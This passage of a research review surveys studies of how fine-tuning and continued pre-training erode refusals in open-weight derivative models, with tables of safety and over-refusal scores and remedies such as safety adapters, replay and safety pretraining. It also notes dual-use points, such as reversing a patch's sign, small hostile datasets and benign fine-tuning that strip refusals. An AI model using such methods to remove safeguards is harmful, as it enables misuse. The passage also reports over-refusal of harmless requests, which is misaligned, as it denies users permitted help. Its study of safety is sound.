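Most derivatives come from individuals and companies, not governments, and adapt a model to a task. Han and Takahashi (2026), of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, published a census of such models in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They began with four popular models of one to two billion parameters and found 2,688 derivatives on Hugging Face. They kept the 1,298 whose model cards used certain words about fine-tuning or safety, and had a language model check what each card documented.

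About 82% of these cards described the task and 28% named the training data. Only 147, or 11%, mentioned safety, compared with 14% for derivatives of the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Cards that advertised the removal of refusals also counted as mentioning safety.

Han and Takahashi hand-picked derivatives for testing from those with the best-documented model cards. They deliberately included models whose makers had removed refusals or trained on harmful answers, and they warn that their averages don't estimate how often derivatives in general lose safety. Most of the models were fine-tuned, so the results don't measure losses from continued pre-training.

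They ran 15 public benchmarks, five of them on general safety. The table shows how each small derivative's score differs from that of its family's instruct model, in points out of 100. A minus sign in the last column means more over-refusal.

| Derivative | Purpose | Safety | Acceptance of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 3.2 1B family* | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, trained on content-safety data | −14.2 | −0.8 |
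| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions, Russian-tuned | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| *Qwen3 1.7B family* | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
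| hh_harmful | Trained on harmful answers | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard | Checking content against rules | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | +18.5 | −29.7 |

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group, but that average includes Meta's own base model, which scored 17.5 points below the instruct model. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points.

Even that loss may mostly reflect which model the makers started from. The researchers also compared each model's weights with the instruct model's, in one matrix near the middle of the network. Meta's base model, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct each differed by 18.3%, while the other five derivatives differed by 0.9% to 3.8%. The makers of Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct therefore most likely started from the base model. The other five lost an average of 0.9 points, and that average includes the model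 whose maker tried to remove refusals.

The Qwen models, by contrast, gained an average of 0.7 points on safety. But they also refused 20 points more of the harmless requests, so the gain is hardly an improvement. The tool-using model had the largest safety gain and refused the most harmless requests. Sushi-Coder is the clearest case of apparent erosion. It lost 13.5 points, even though its weights stayed within 2% of the instruct model's and its training data was about programming.

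Small differences in this table mean little. Han and Takahashi used three language models as judges, and all three agreed on only 22% of the answers. Every tested model also received a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, telling it to refuse unsafe requests. A derivative whose safety tuning had partly eroded might still follow that instruction, but someone running the model privately could leave it out. The model built to remove refusals scored only 1.9 points below its parent, which suggests that either the removal failed or the test did not detect it.

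The averages for larger models are also hard to interpret. On average, four derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.4 points higher on safety than their parent, and four derivatives of the much newer Qwen3.5 27B scored 2.3 points lower than theirs. The first group includes both a safety classifier and a model trained on harmful answers, and the second includes two models whose makers set out to weaken refusals.

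Some derivatives were safer than their parents. Vikhr-Instruct scored higher on general safety and gave 11.6 points less help with cyberattacks, although its model card doesn't mention safety. CyberXP Agent, the closest of these models to one built for a profession, gave 16.2 points less help with cyberattacks than its parent while accepting more harmless requests. Aegis-SFT-DPO, whose card advertises content safety, had the largest loss in the table. Hosts therefore can't rely on a model's card to judge its safety. Neither Chae and colleagues nor Han and Takahashi tested a model for answering medical, legal or financial questions, and results for programmers' tools are weak evidence about such models.

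Han and Takahashi also offer a patch, which they call the Safety Direction Adapter. They compute a direction v in the instruct model, much as Oppong and colleagues did in English, and scale it to length 1. They then change certain weight matrices W in each derivative:

W_new = W + λ v(vᵀW)

The term v(vᵀW) is the part of the matrix's output that lies along v. With λ = 0.2, the setting for the main tests on small models, the patch makes that part 20% stronger and leaves the rest unchanged. The patch needs no further training, and the same one serves every derivative in a family.

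In the Llama 1B group, the patch raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the instruct model's 55.8, while the acceptance of harmless requests fell by 2.1 points. The trade-off was worse for the Qwen 27B derivatives, where safety rose by 5.6 points and acceptance fell by 7.6. The noisy judging affects these gains too, since scoring the small models with a single judge could show a loss in safety instead of an improvement. Han and Takahashi didn't test the patch against attackers who adapt to it, and they warn that anyone can weaken refusals by reversing the patch's sign.

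## Which kinds of further training weaken refusal most, and why?

Among harmless kinds of training, fine-tuning on general instructions has caused the largest losses of refusal, especially when it can change every weight. A hundred examples can be enough to weaken refusal. Continued pre-training on ordinary text seems to do less damage, but no published study appears to have measured refusals after both kinds of training on the same model. Fine-tuned models can usually still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so the most likely cause is a weaker link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

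### The 2023 finding

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They sent the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on Dolly also raised the share for both models.

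Higher learning rates and smaller batches of examples also generally made Llama more harmful, though extra passes through the data didn't always do so. After further training, safety tuning failed most consistently on requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes but didn't test them. The two models they studied might have forgotten their safety tuning, or training for helpfulness might conflict with training for harmlessness. Those models are now old, but researchers still debate both explanations.

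### Eight models and five datasets

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test so far in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless English datasets. Three contain general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, which is about programming), and two contain a single kind of task each (maths word problems in GSM8K and medical exam questions in MedQA).

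Cao and colleagues used LoRA to train three versions of each model on each dataset, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. This produced 120 models, and they made another 18 by training all the weights of two of the original models on the three instruction datasets. Every run used 1,600 examples. They then sent each model 288 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether the answers complied.

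The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models fulfilled, averaged over the three seeds.

| Model | Original | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LoRA* | | | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 47 | 45 | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3 | 26 | 28 | 28 | 3 | 3 |
| Ministral 8B | 24 | 66 | 50 | 83 | 24 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7 | 21 | 14 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
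| OLMo 2 13B | 1 | 23 | 38 | 9 | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 1 | 19 | 15 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| *All weights* | | | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 79 | 69 | 79 | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 3 | 47 | 47 | 62 | – | – |

LoRA training raised harmful compliance by a median of 22 points with Alpaca, 22 with Dolly and 15 with Code-Alpaca. These medians exclude Qwen3 30B-A3B, which activates only part of its network for each token. Training on maths or medical questions had little effect, except that GSM8K made OLMo 2 much more compliant. Training all the weights weakened refusal considerably more than LoRA did.

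The random seed made a surprising difference. Three LoRA versions of Qwen3 14B, trained on Code-Alpaca with different seeds, fulfilled 10%, 13% and 36% of the harmful requests. The three versions of Llama with all weights trained on Dolly fulfilled between 54% and 84%. A laboratory that tests one training run therefore can't assume that a repeat will be equally safe. The safety loss in a published derivative such as Sushi-Coder may likewise owe as much to one unlucky run as to its programming data.

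Other results make the distinction between training on instructions and training on tasks less clear. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K caused a substantial loss of safety, though training the same model on the same dataset left refusals intact here.

Differences in training settings or safety tests may explain the conflict. The starting model also matters. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that training Llama-2-7B-Chat on a narrow task, summarising conversations, raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same training barely affected Google's Gemma 1.1 7B.

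### Models that still recognise harmful requests

A model might refuse less because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input. They trained the probes on each original model, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They used the hidden states at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template, which comes just before the answer.

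To measure how well a probe separates the two kinds of request, they calculated

d′ = (average score on harmful requests − average score on harmless requests) / spread of the scores

and divided the fine-tuned model's d′ by the original's. Suppose the averages are 10 points apart in the original model, with a spread of 1, and 5 points apart after fine-tuning, with a spread of 1.3. Then d′ falls from 10 to about 3.8, and the fine-tuned model keeps 38% of the original separation.

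All 138 models kept at least 97% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request, even a version of Ministral that fulfilled 92% of the harmful ones. At the end of the template, models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by 10 points or more kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the rest. Harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless ones, and those the model fulfilled had shifted furthest.

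One request asked for instructions for robbing a bank. The original Llama 3.1 and a version trained on GSM8K refused, but a version trained on Alpaca began to list the steps. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, this request scored about 1 at the end of the template in the two models that refused and 0.52 in the Alpaca version.

A probe shows what information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, so the probes may have partly detected differences in style rather than harmfulness. On requests from other collections, the models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request and 46% at the end of the template. This result is less clear, but it still suggests that most of the change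 happens between reading the request and starting the answer.

### Raw text compared with instructions

OLMo 2 13B Instruct allows a rough comparison between continued pre-training and fine-tuning. When Yamaguchi and colleagues continued its pre-training on 200 million tokens of web text, its safety score fell by about 8 points out of 100. After Cao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,600 Dolly examples, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose by 37 percentage points. Those examples would total less than a million tokens even at 500 tokens each. The fine-tuning also used LoRA, while the continued pre-training could change every weight.

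Yamaguchi and colleagues' score includes jailbreaks and over-refusal, so the two losses aren't in the same units. The MedQA results also show that fine-tuning isn't always worse. But the number of tokens clearly predicts the damage poorly, and the format of the data probably matters a lot.

The learning rate matters in both kinds of training, as Li and Lee's LoRA runs showed for raw text. But a lower learning rate can't easily explain why raw text seems to do less harm, because Li and Lee trained all the weights at 3 × 10⁻⁵, slightly above the 2 × 10⁻⁵ that Cao and colleagues used when they also trained all the weights.

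Changing fewer weights usually helps preserve refusal, at least when the training set is small. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. Training all the weights raised the share of harmful answers from 6.2% to 75.4%, while LoRA, which trains far fewer weights, lowered it to 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA figure rose to 44.8%.

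Guo and colleagues' full training was unusually destructive. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A laboratory that checked its model's general abilities would probably have noticed the drop and used gentler settings.

Nobody seems to have compared refusals between two copies of one instruct model, one trained on newspaper articles and the other on questions and answers about the same articles, with the same number of tokens and the same learning rate. Nobody seems to have tested how the amount of raw text or the learning rate affects refusals either. Chen and Lee compared formats on one model, but they measured toxicity rather than refusals.

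For the national laboratory, the fine-tuning that usually follows continued pre-training may weaken refusals more than training on the newspapers and textbooks does. The effect would depend largely on whether the fine-tuning data included refusals.

### Overwriting the weights

In the simplest account of catastrophic forgetting, new training overwrites the weights that refusals depend on. Safety tuning leaves the weights at a point where the loss on safety data is low. Later training moves them to suit other data, and nothing in that data pulls them back. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, estimate how much the safety loss then rises:

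L(θ_after) − L(θ_before) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ ρ(H) ‖Δθ‖²

L is the loss on the safety data, and Δθ is the change later training makes to the weights. H describes how sharply the safety loss curves around the starting point, and ρ(H) is the curvature in the direction where it curves most. The upper limit on the damage grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so moving them twice as far quadruples it.

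Ung and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2 7B on a safety task and an ordinary task, in both orders. Accuracy on questions about social bias fell by 43 points after training on school science questions. In the reverse order, accuracy on the science questions fell by only one point. Two of the three safety tasks also had sharper curvature than the ordinary tasks, which fits the formula. But none of these tasks involved refusing a dangerous request.

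This account explains why high learning rates do more harm and why it helps to freeze weights, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did. It also fits the experiments in *Unforgotten Safety*, which show that general methods against forgetting preserve safety tuning too. But it doesn't explain why, with the same learning rate and number of steps, training on 1,600 maths problems left most models' refusals intact while training on 1,600 Alpaca examples didn't. So the direction in which the weights move must matter as well as the distance.

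Some researchers blame the weakening of refusal on particular training examples whose gradients (the weight changes they produce) conflict with safety tuning. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, which reduced the damage but left most of it. Llama still gave harmful answers to 53% or 67% of requests, depending on how they measured conflict, compared with 76% after training on 100 random examples.

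### The first few words of an answer

Refusals may be fragile because they depend so much on how an answer begins. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also found that the chat and base models' next-token probabilities in harmful answers differed much more at the first few tokens than later on, which suggests that safety tuning had mainly changed the opening.

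The opening words of an answer strongly affect the rest of it. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that fell to 2.1%, because a refusal is the natural way to continue those words.

A small change in probabilities can flip the whole answer. Suppose that, for a given request, a model gives a 60% probability to an opening that refuses and 40% to one that complies, and always picks the more likely one. If training shifts 15 percentage points from refusal to compliance, the model goes from always refusing the request to always fulfilling it.

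Qi and colleagues tested the idea by penalising changes to the first five tokens of each answer during fine-tuning. After training on conversation summaries with this penalty, Llama gave harmful answers to 3.2% of requests, compared with 23.4% without it, and its summaries were almost as good. Cao and colleagues' results also fit the idea, since the probe readings changed just before the first word of the answer.

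It is less clear where in the network the change occurs. Guo and colleagues point to the final layers, because replacing the fine-tuned model's final-layer state with the original model's recovered 97% of the original preference for refusing. This test would give a high figure wherever the change began, since the final state almost determines the next word. Cao and colleagues found that the readings had already changed by the middle of the network in five of their eight models.

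### Learning to comply, and losing the cue to refuse

Alpaca and Dolly may weaken refusal because they teach a model to comply with requests that look like those in its training data. Nearly all the requests in them get a helpful answer. An instruction to list or explain something has much the same form as many harmful requests, while a maths problem doesn't. This explanation fits the results better than the idea that the model learns to comply with everything, since GSM8K and MedQA also answer every question but did little harm to most models, though it doesn't account for GSM8K's effect on OLMo 2.

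Raw text contains few requests of this kind, so training on it should make a model little more compliant. That could explain why continued pre-training seems to do less damage, but not why the OLMo 2 models still lost five to eight points.

The missing chat template might explain some of that loss. Models learn to refuse within the template, so its markers may act as a cue. Long training on documents without those markers could weaken the model's response to them. The toxicity results from Chen and Lee's template experiment give this explanation some support.

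But using the template doesn't protect refusals by itself. Cao and colleagues formatted all their examples with each model's own template, and the instruction data still weakened refusals. The difference may be that Chen and Lee left the user's turn empty, so their training data had no examples of complying with a request. Checking this would require repeating their experiment with a test of refusals.

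### Similarity between the old data and the new

Safety tuning may also wear off faster when the new data resembles the data used for the safety tuning. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) could test this because they did the safety tuning themselves, on the base version of Llama 2 7B. They mixed safety examples into ordinary chat data, choosing the examples most similar to the Alpaca dataset for one model and the least similar for another. They judged similarity by comparing the hidden states the examples produced.

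After training on 5,000 safety examples, both models gave harmful answers to about 7% of requests. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the rate to 44.7% for the model whose safety data resembled Alpaca and 39.7% for the other. The gap widened to about 10 points when the researchers mixed some safety examples into Alpaca.

The effect looks real but modest. With 1,000 safety examples, a random selection did worse than both the similar and the dissimilar selections, which the theory doesn't predict. The amount of safety data seems to matter more. A model trained on all 7,774 examples gave harmful answers to 32.3% of requests after the same fine-tuning.

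Newspapers and official reports look very different from lists of harmful requests and refusals. If similarity matters, training on newspapers and reports should weaken refusal less than training on Alpaca, but Hsiung and colleagues didn't test raw text.

### Masked or erased?

A model that has stopped refusing may still have much of what refusal requires. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that models often stop applying their knowledge to a task even though they still have it.

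Their clearest evidence comes from a model trained on invented biographies. They first taught it facts about 100,000 people, such as birthdays, and how to answer questions about those facts. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. But when they briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people, its accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%. The retraining data didn't contain the facts about that other half, so the model must still have known them.

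A few safety examples can restore refusals just as quickly. Zheng and colleagues used a small, deliberately hostile dataset to reduce Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score from 100% to 0%, then restored it to about 99% with ten examples of refusals. Guo and colleagues also needed only ten safety examples to reverse the effect of 100 Alpaca examples.

This evidence is weaker than the birthday result, because refusals are much the same whatever the request, so ten examples might teach a new habit instead of uncovering an old one. But when Hsiung and colleagues mixed 1,000 safety examples into the chat data for a base model, it still gave harmful answers to about 22% of requests. The set-ups differ, but the contrast suggests that the fine-tuned models had kept something useful from their safety tuning. The probe results also suggest this.

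It isn't certain that this also holds after continued pre-training. Li and Lee's Llama 2 model kept its general knowledge, with its MMLU score rising from 46.6 to 49.1 after a billion tokens of Chinese text. But nobody seems to have tested whether a model retrained on raw text still recognises harmful requests, or whether a few examples can restore its refusals.

### Refusals in base models

Continued pre-training might also pull an instruct model back towards its base model. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a theoretical argument by Ji and colleagues that aligned models tend to return to their pre-training behaviour after further training. Li and Lee's results only partly fit this argument. Their model's score on an English truthfulness test fell from 44.6 to 40.2, close to the base model's 39.0, but its toxicity on English prompts stayed close to zero, compared with 20.3% for the base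 model.

Even fully reverting a model to its base version wouldn't always remove every refusal, because some base models already decline many harmful requests. Their pre-training data includes ordinary writing, which contains plenty of refusals, and newer models' data may also include chatbot answers. In Qi and colleagues' 2024 tests, the base version of Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answer to about 31% of requests, and the base version of Gemma 7B to about 15%, though these figures count rambling and other failures to answer as well as refusals.

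A derivative may therefore refuse some requests even if its makers started from a base model and did no safety tuning. A host can't conclude from a few refusals that the original developer's safety tuning has survived.

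## Can refusals be kept or restored when a model is retrained?

Most refusals can probably be kept through retraining, or restored afterwards, with deliberate effort. The original developer can build safety into pre-training, and whoever retrains the model can protect its refusals during training or teach them again at the end. But nearly all the evidence comes from fine-tuning. The main remedies tested on continued pre-training of an instruct model are Chen and Lee's chat template and Yamaguchi and colleagues' frozen columns.

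These remedies protect against accidents. None of them reliably stops a person who has the weights and wants the refusals gone.

### Teaching refusals during pre-training

A developer training a model from scratch can include safety material from the start. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did this with 1.7-billion-parameter models. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful texts so that they explained the risks. They turned the worst texts into conversations in which an assistant politely declines a harmful request, and then into articles about why such requests are wrong. They also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages to help the model tell them from safe ones.

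All the models then went through the same instruction and safety tuning, after which they fulfilled almost no harmful requests. The differences appeared only when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them on GSM8K, the set of harmless maths problems.

| Pre-training data | Attack success rate after maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
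| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles on why requests are wrong | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | about 8% |

Removing all the harmful text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Timing also seems to matter, because using the tags only during instruction tuning left the attack success rate at about 30%.

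Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tested the model that Maini and colleagues had released and confirmed that it keeps more of its safety after maths training than an ordinary model of the same size. But they also found it much less capable, averaging 27.4% on tests of knowledge, common sense and maths. Maini and colleagues had found little loss on a wider set of benchmarks, so it is uncertain how much usefulness is lost.

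Shang and colleagues then used the safe model as a teacher for ordinary "student" models. The student writes an answer to a safety prompt, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 48.2% on the same ability tests. After maths training, its attack success rate rose by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 points for a model with ordinary safety tuning alone. The method also worked on Llama models of three and eight billion parameters. A laboratory that can't afford to pre-train a model might therefore benefit from somebody else's safety pre-training.

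### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals matter less if the model doesn't know the dangerous answer. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary for general readers by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, gives the example of a model that never refuses questions about bombs but is unlikely to be much help because it doesn't know how to make one.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of these models, they filtered out documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a blocklist. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. Another version used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtered models scored close to chance on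 some tests of weapons-related biology, with little or no loss in other subjects.

The researchers then trained the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This is closer to continued pre-training than most of the experiments on remedies. The filtered models learned nothing dangerous from it, so their scores on the biology test didn't change. But the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that adds small adapters to a finished model to disrupt its processing of dangerous topics. The result shows that harmless raw text can undo a safeguard added after pre-training, although circuit breaking isn't the same as refusal.

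Filtering also slowed deliberate relearning. The filtered models generally still had less knowledge than the unfiltered one, even after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers.

There are several things that filtering can't cover:

- **Information in the prompt.** When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered model. A model with a search tool could find such material for itself.
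- **Harm that needs no special knowledge.** A model can write insults or threats without any rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtering out generally harmful text didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning attacks.
- **The new training data.** A laboratory that continues pre-training on virology papers may put back the knowledge that the original developer removed.

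The models were also base models, and O'Brien and colleagues tested them on one subject, mostly with multiple-choice questions. The study therefore doesn't show what happens to refusals.

### Protecting refusals during training

Developers who start from someone else's model usually can't change its pre-training, but they can change how they retrain it. The simplest approach is to mix safety examples into the new data. More elaborate methods come from continual learning, the study of how to teach a network new tasks without it forgetting old ones.

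*Unforgotten Safety* compares several of these methods on Llama 2 7B. The researchers safety-tuned the base model themselves on 10,000 examples, then used LoRA to train it on maths, programming, or judging the sentiment of film reviews. The table shows the attack success rate (%) after each kind of training and the share of maths problems the maths-trained model solved.

| Method | How it protects refusals | Maths | Sentiment | Programming | Maths problems solved |
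|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 24.8 |
| Dark Experience Replay | Replays harmful requests and holds the model to its original outputs | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 22.0 |
| A-GEM | Corrects weight changes that would raise the loss on stored safety examples | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 22.6 |
| Learning without Forgetting | Keeps the hidden states on the new data close to the original ones | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 20.4 |
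| MagMax | Merges the changes from safety tuning and later training | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 22.8 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | Penalises changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 23.8 |

Dark Experience Replay had the best overall balance of safety and usefulness. It minimises

L = L_new + λ‖f(x) − z‖²

where L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data and x is a stored harmful request. The model's current scores for each possible next token are f(x), and z holds the scores from before the new training. The number λ sets how strongly the method protects the old behaviour. The model therefore practises its original response to harmful requests while it learns maths.

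The method needed few stored safety examples. In a harder test, where a tenth of the new training data was harmful, the attack success rate on the maths task was 2.3% with 250 of these examples and 3.5% with 50.

A commercial model would probably be less vulnerable than the 66% attack success rate under plain fine-tuning suggests, since maths training did little harm to most of Cao and colleagues' models, which had their developers' full safety tuning. The comparison between methods is still useful. A developer could apply Dark Experience Replay without the original safety data, because anyone with the original weights can run a public set of harmful requests through them and store the outputs. It is unknown how many stored requests would protect a model through training on a billion tokens of newspaper text.

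### Several rounds of retraining

A model may be retrained more than once, and the losses in safety can add up. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA in five fields in turn, with 5,000 examples for each. The table shows its safety score, out of 100, after each round.

| Training method | Original | Medicine | Law | Programming | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
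| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| LoRA with 10% safety data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

These scores average the refusal rate on harmful requests with scores for truthfulness and freedom from social bias, so they are not refusal rates. Refusals make up a third of the total, so losing all of them would lower the score by at most 33 points. At least about half of the 66.5-point fall under ordinary LoRA must have come from truthfulness and bias. This may also be why mixing in safety data helped only partly, since examples of refusals don't obviously teach a model to be truthful.

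SafeAnchor probably did help preserve refusals. After training on the first three fields, the model trained with SafeAnchor scored 81.3 on a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, compared with 38.7 for the one trained with ordinary LoRA.

SafeAnchor works by finding the directions in which weight changes would affect safety and limiting movement along them:

1. **Find the directions.** The method runs 500 safety examples through the model and calculates how each LoRA weight affects the probability of the right answer. It then finds the combinations of weights that matter most. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the total effect.
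2. **Remove them from the update.** If g is the weight change that the new data calls for, and the columns of V are the safety directions, the method uses g − VVᵀg instead. Suppose a layer has two weights and safety depends only on the first. A change of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). In layers that matter less for safety, the method allows some of the removed change back in.
3. **Hold the answers steady.** An extra term in the loss penalises changes to the model's output probabilities on the safety examples.
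4. **Test and repair.** After each field, the method measures refusals on 200 other harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%, it trains for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and the new data.
5. **Update the directions.** The method repeats the first step on the retrained model and combines the old and new directions before the next field.

The second step produced most of the gain, raising the score from 43.6 to 82.4 after training in three fields. The loss term and the repairs together added only about three points.

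Guo, Wu and Yiu tested SafeAnchor only on LoRA fine-tuning of seven-billion-parameter models. Continued pre-training on a new language may need larger changes to the weights, which could overlap more with the safety directions.

### Adding refusals afterwards

A developer can also retrain first and then repeat the safety tuning. Lim and colleagues did this with SEA-LION v2.1, a derivative of Llama 3 8B further pre-trained on Southeast Asian languages. They used 25,000 examples, half toxic and half harmless, based on Singlish posts from Singaporean forums. GPT-4o wrote the refusals.

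Before this tuning, SEA-LION refused only 9.3% of the toxic prompts. Llama 3 8B refused only 15.6%, so it also failed to refuse most of the prompts that SEA-LION didn't refuse. Supervised fine-tuning raised SEA-LION's refusal rate to 98.5%. Adding Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) afterward, a kind of preference training that learns from single answers marked good or bad, raised it to 99.6%.

The choice of training examples had a large effect on over-refusal. After supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO, the model refused 1.0% of harmless prompts. It refused 30.6% when Lim and colleagues left harmless prompts out of the KTO stage. They also used only toxic prompts for direct preference optimization, after which the model refused 24.0% of harmless prompts with prior supervised fine-tuning and 69.4% without it. A model whose preference training includes only toxic prompts can apparently learn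 to refuse nearly anything that looks similar.

The model refused 99.6% of the toxic prompts, but the share of answers classified as toxic fell only from 50.5% to 8.7%, so the classifier must have counted many refusals as toxic. The study tested toxic language, not requests for dangerous instructions, but it shows that relatively little data can teach a model to refuse after continued pre-training.

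In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) try to avoid repeating the whole process for every derivative by using one adapter for a whole family of models, like Han and Takahashi's patch. They deliberately weaken the safety of a copy of a safe model, then train a LoRA adapter to make the copy behave like the original. They keep the adapter only in the layers that react more to harmful requests than to harmless ones. For each new derivative, they need only a few examples to set one number per layer, which controls the adapter's strength there.

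Wang and colleagues tested this on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on four tasks such as sorting news articles. On average, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 32.2% to 39.9%, and the adapter brought it down to 28.4%. The improvement for Llama 3 8B was only 4.4 points.

The absolute attack success rates depend heavily on the judge. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate under the main judge was about 43% after fine-tuning and 32% with the adapter. Under a second judge, which scored a sample of the same tests, 80 of 2,400 attacks succeeded after fine-tuning (about 3%) and 11 succeeded with the adapter (about 0.5%). The adapter lowered the rate under both judges, but the fine-tuned model looks dangerous without it only under the main judge.

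### Continued pre-training that raises safety

Continued pre-training doesn't have to make a model less safe. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) continued pre-training a 1.4-billion-parameter base Llama 2 model on web text selected for its unsafe content. The model wrote 16 continuations of each passage instead of just predicting the next token. A second model judged their safety and quality, and direct preference optimization then trained the first model towards the best continuation and away from the worst.

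The model's average safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1, and its general abilities improved slightly. Ordinary next-token training on the same kind of text lowered the safety score to 75.5, while training on cleaner text left it at 77.0. The gain therefore came from the judging, which makes the method closer to preference training than to ordinary continued pre-training. A simpler version without a judge, which may suit more laboratories, trained the model on continuations that another model had rewritten to be safe and raised the score to about 85.

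These scores mostly measure whether a base model continues a text safely. Tan and colleagues didn't start with an instruct model, so their results don't show whether the method would preserve refusals. The method also takes a lot of computing power, as they used 64 graphics processors for a model much smaller than most national models.

### Cost, usefulness and over-refusal

The remedies differ in what they need and in their side effects.

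| Remedy | What it needs | Effect on usefulness | Effect on over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety material in pre-training (Maini and colleagues) | Pre-training from scratch, with billions of tokens of rewritten text | Disputed | No clear increase |
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Pre-training from scratch, with less than 1% extra computing | Little or none outside the filtered subject | Not tested |
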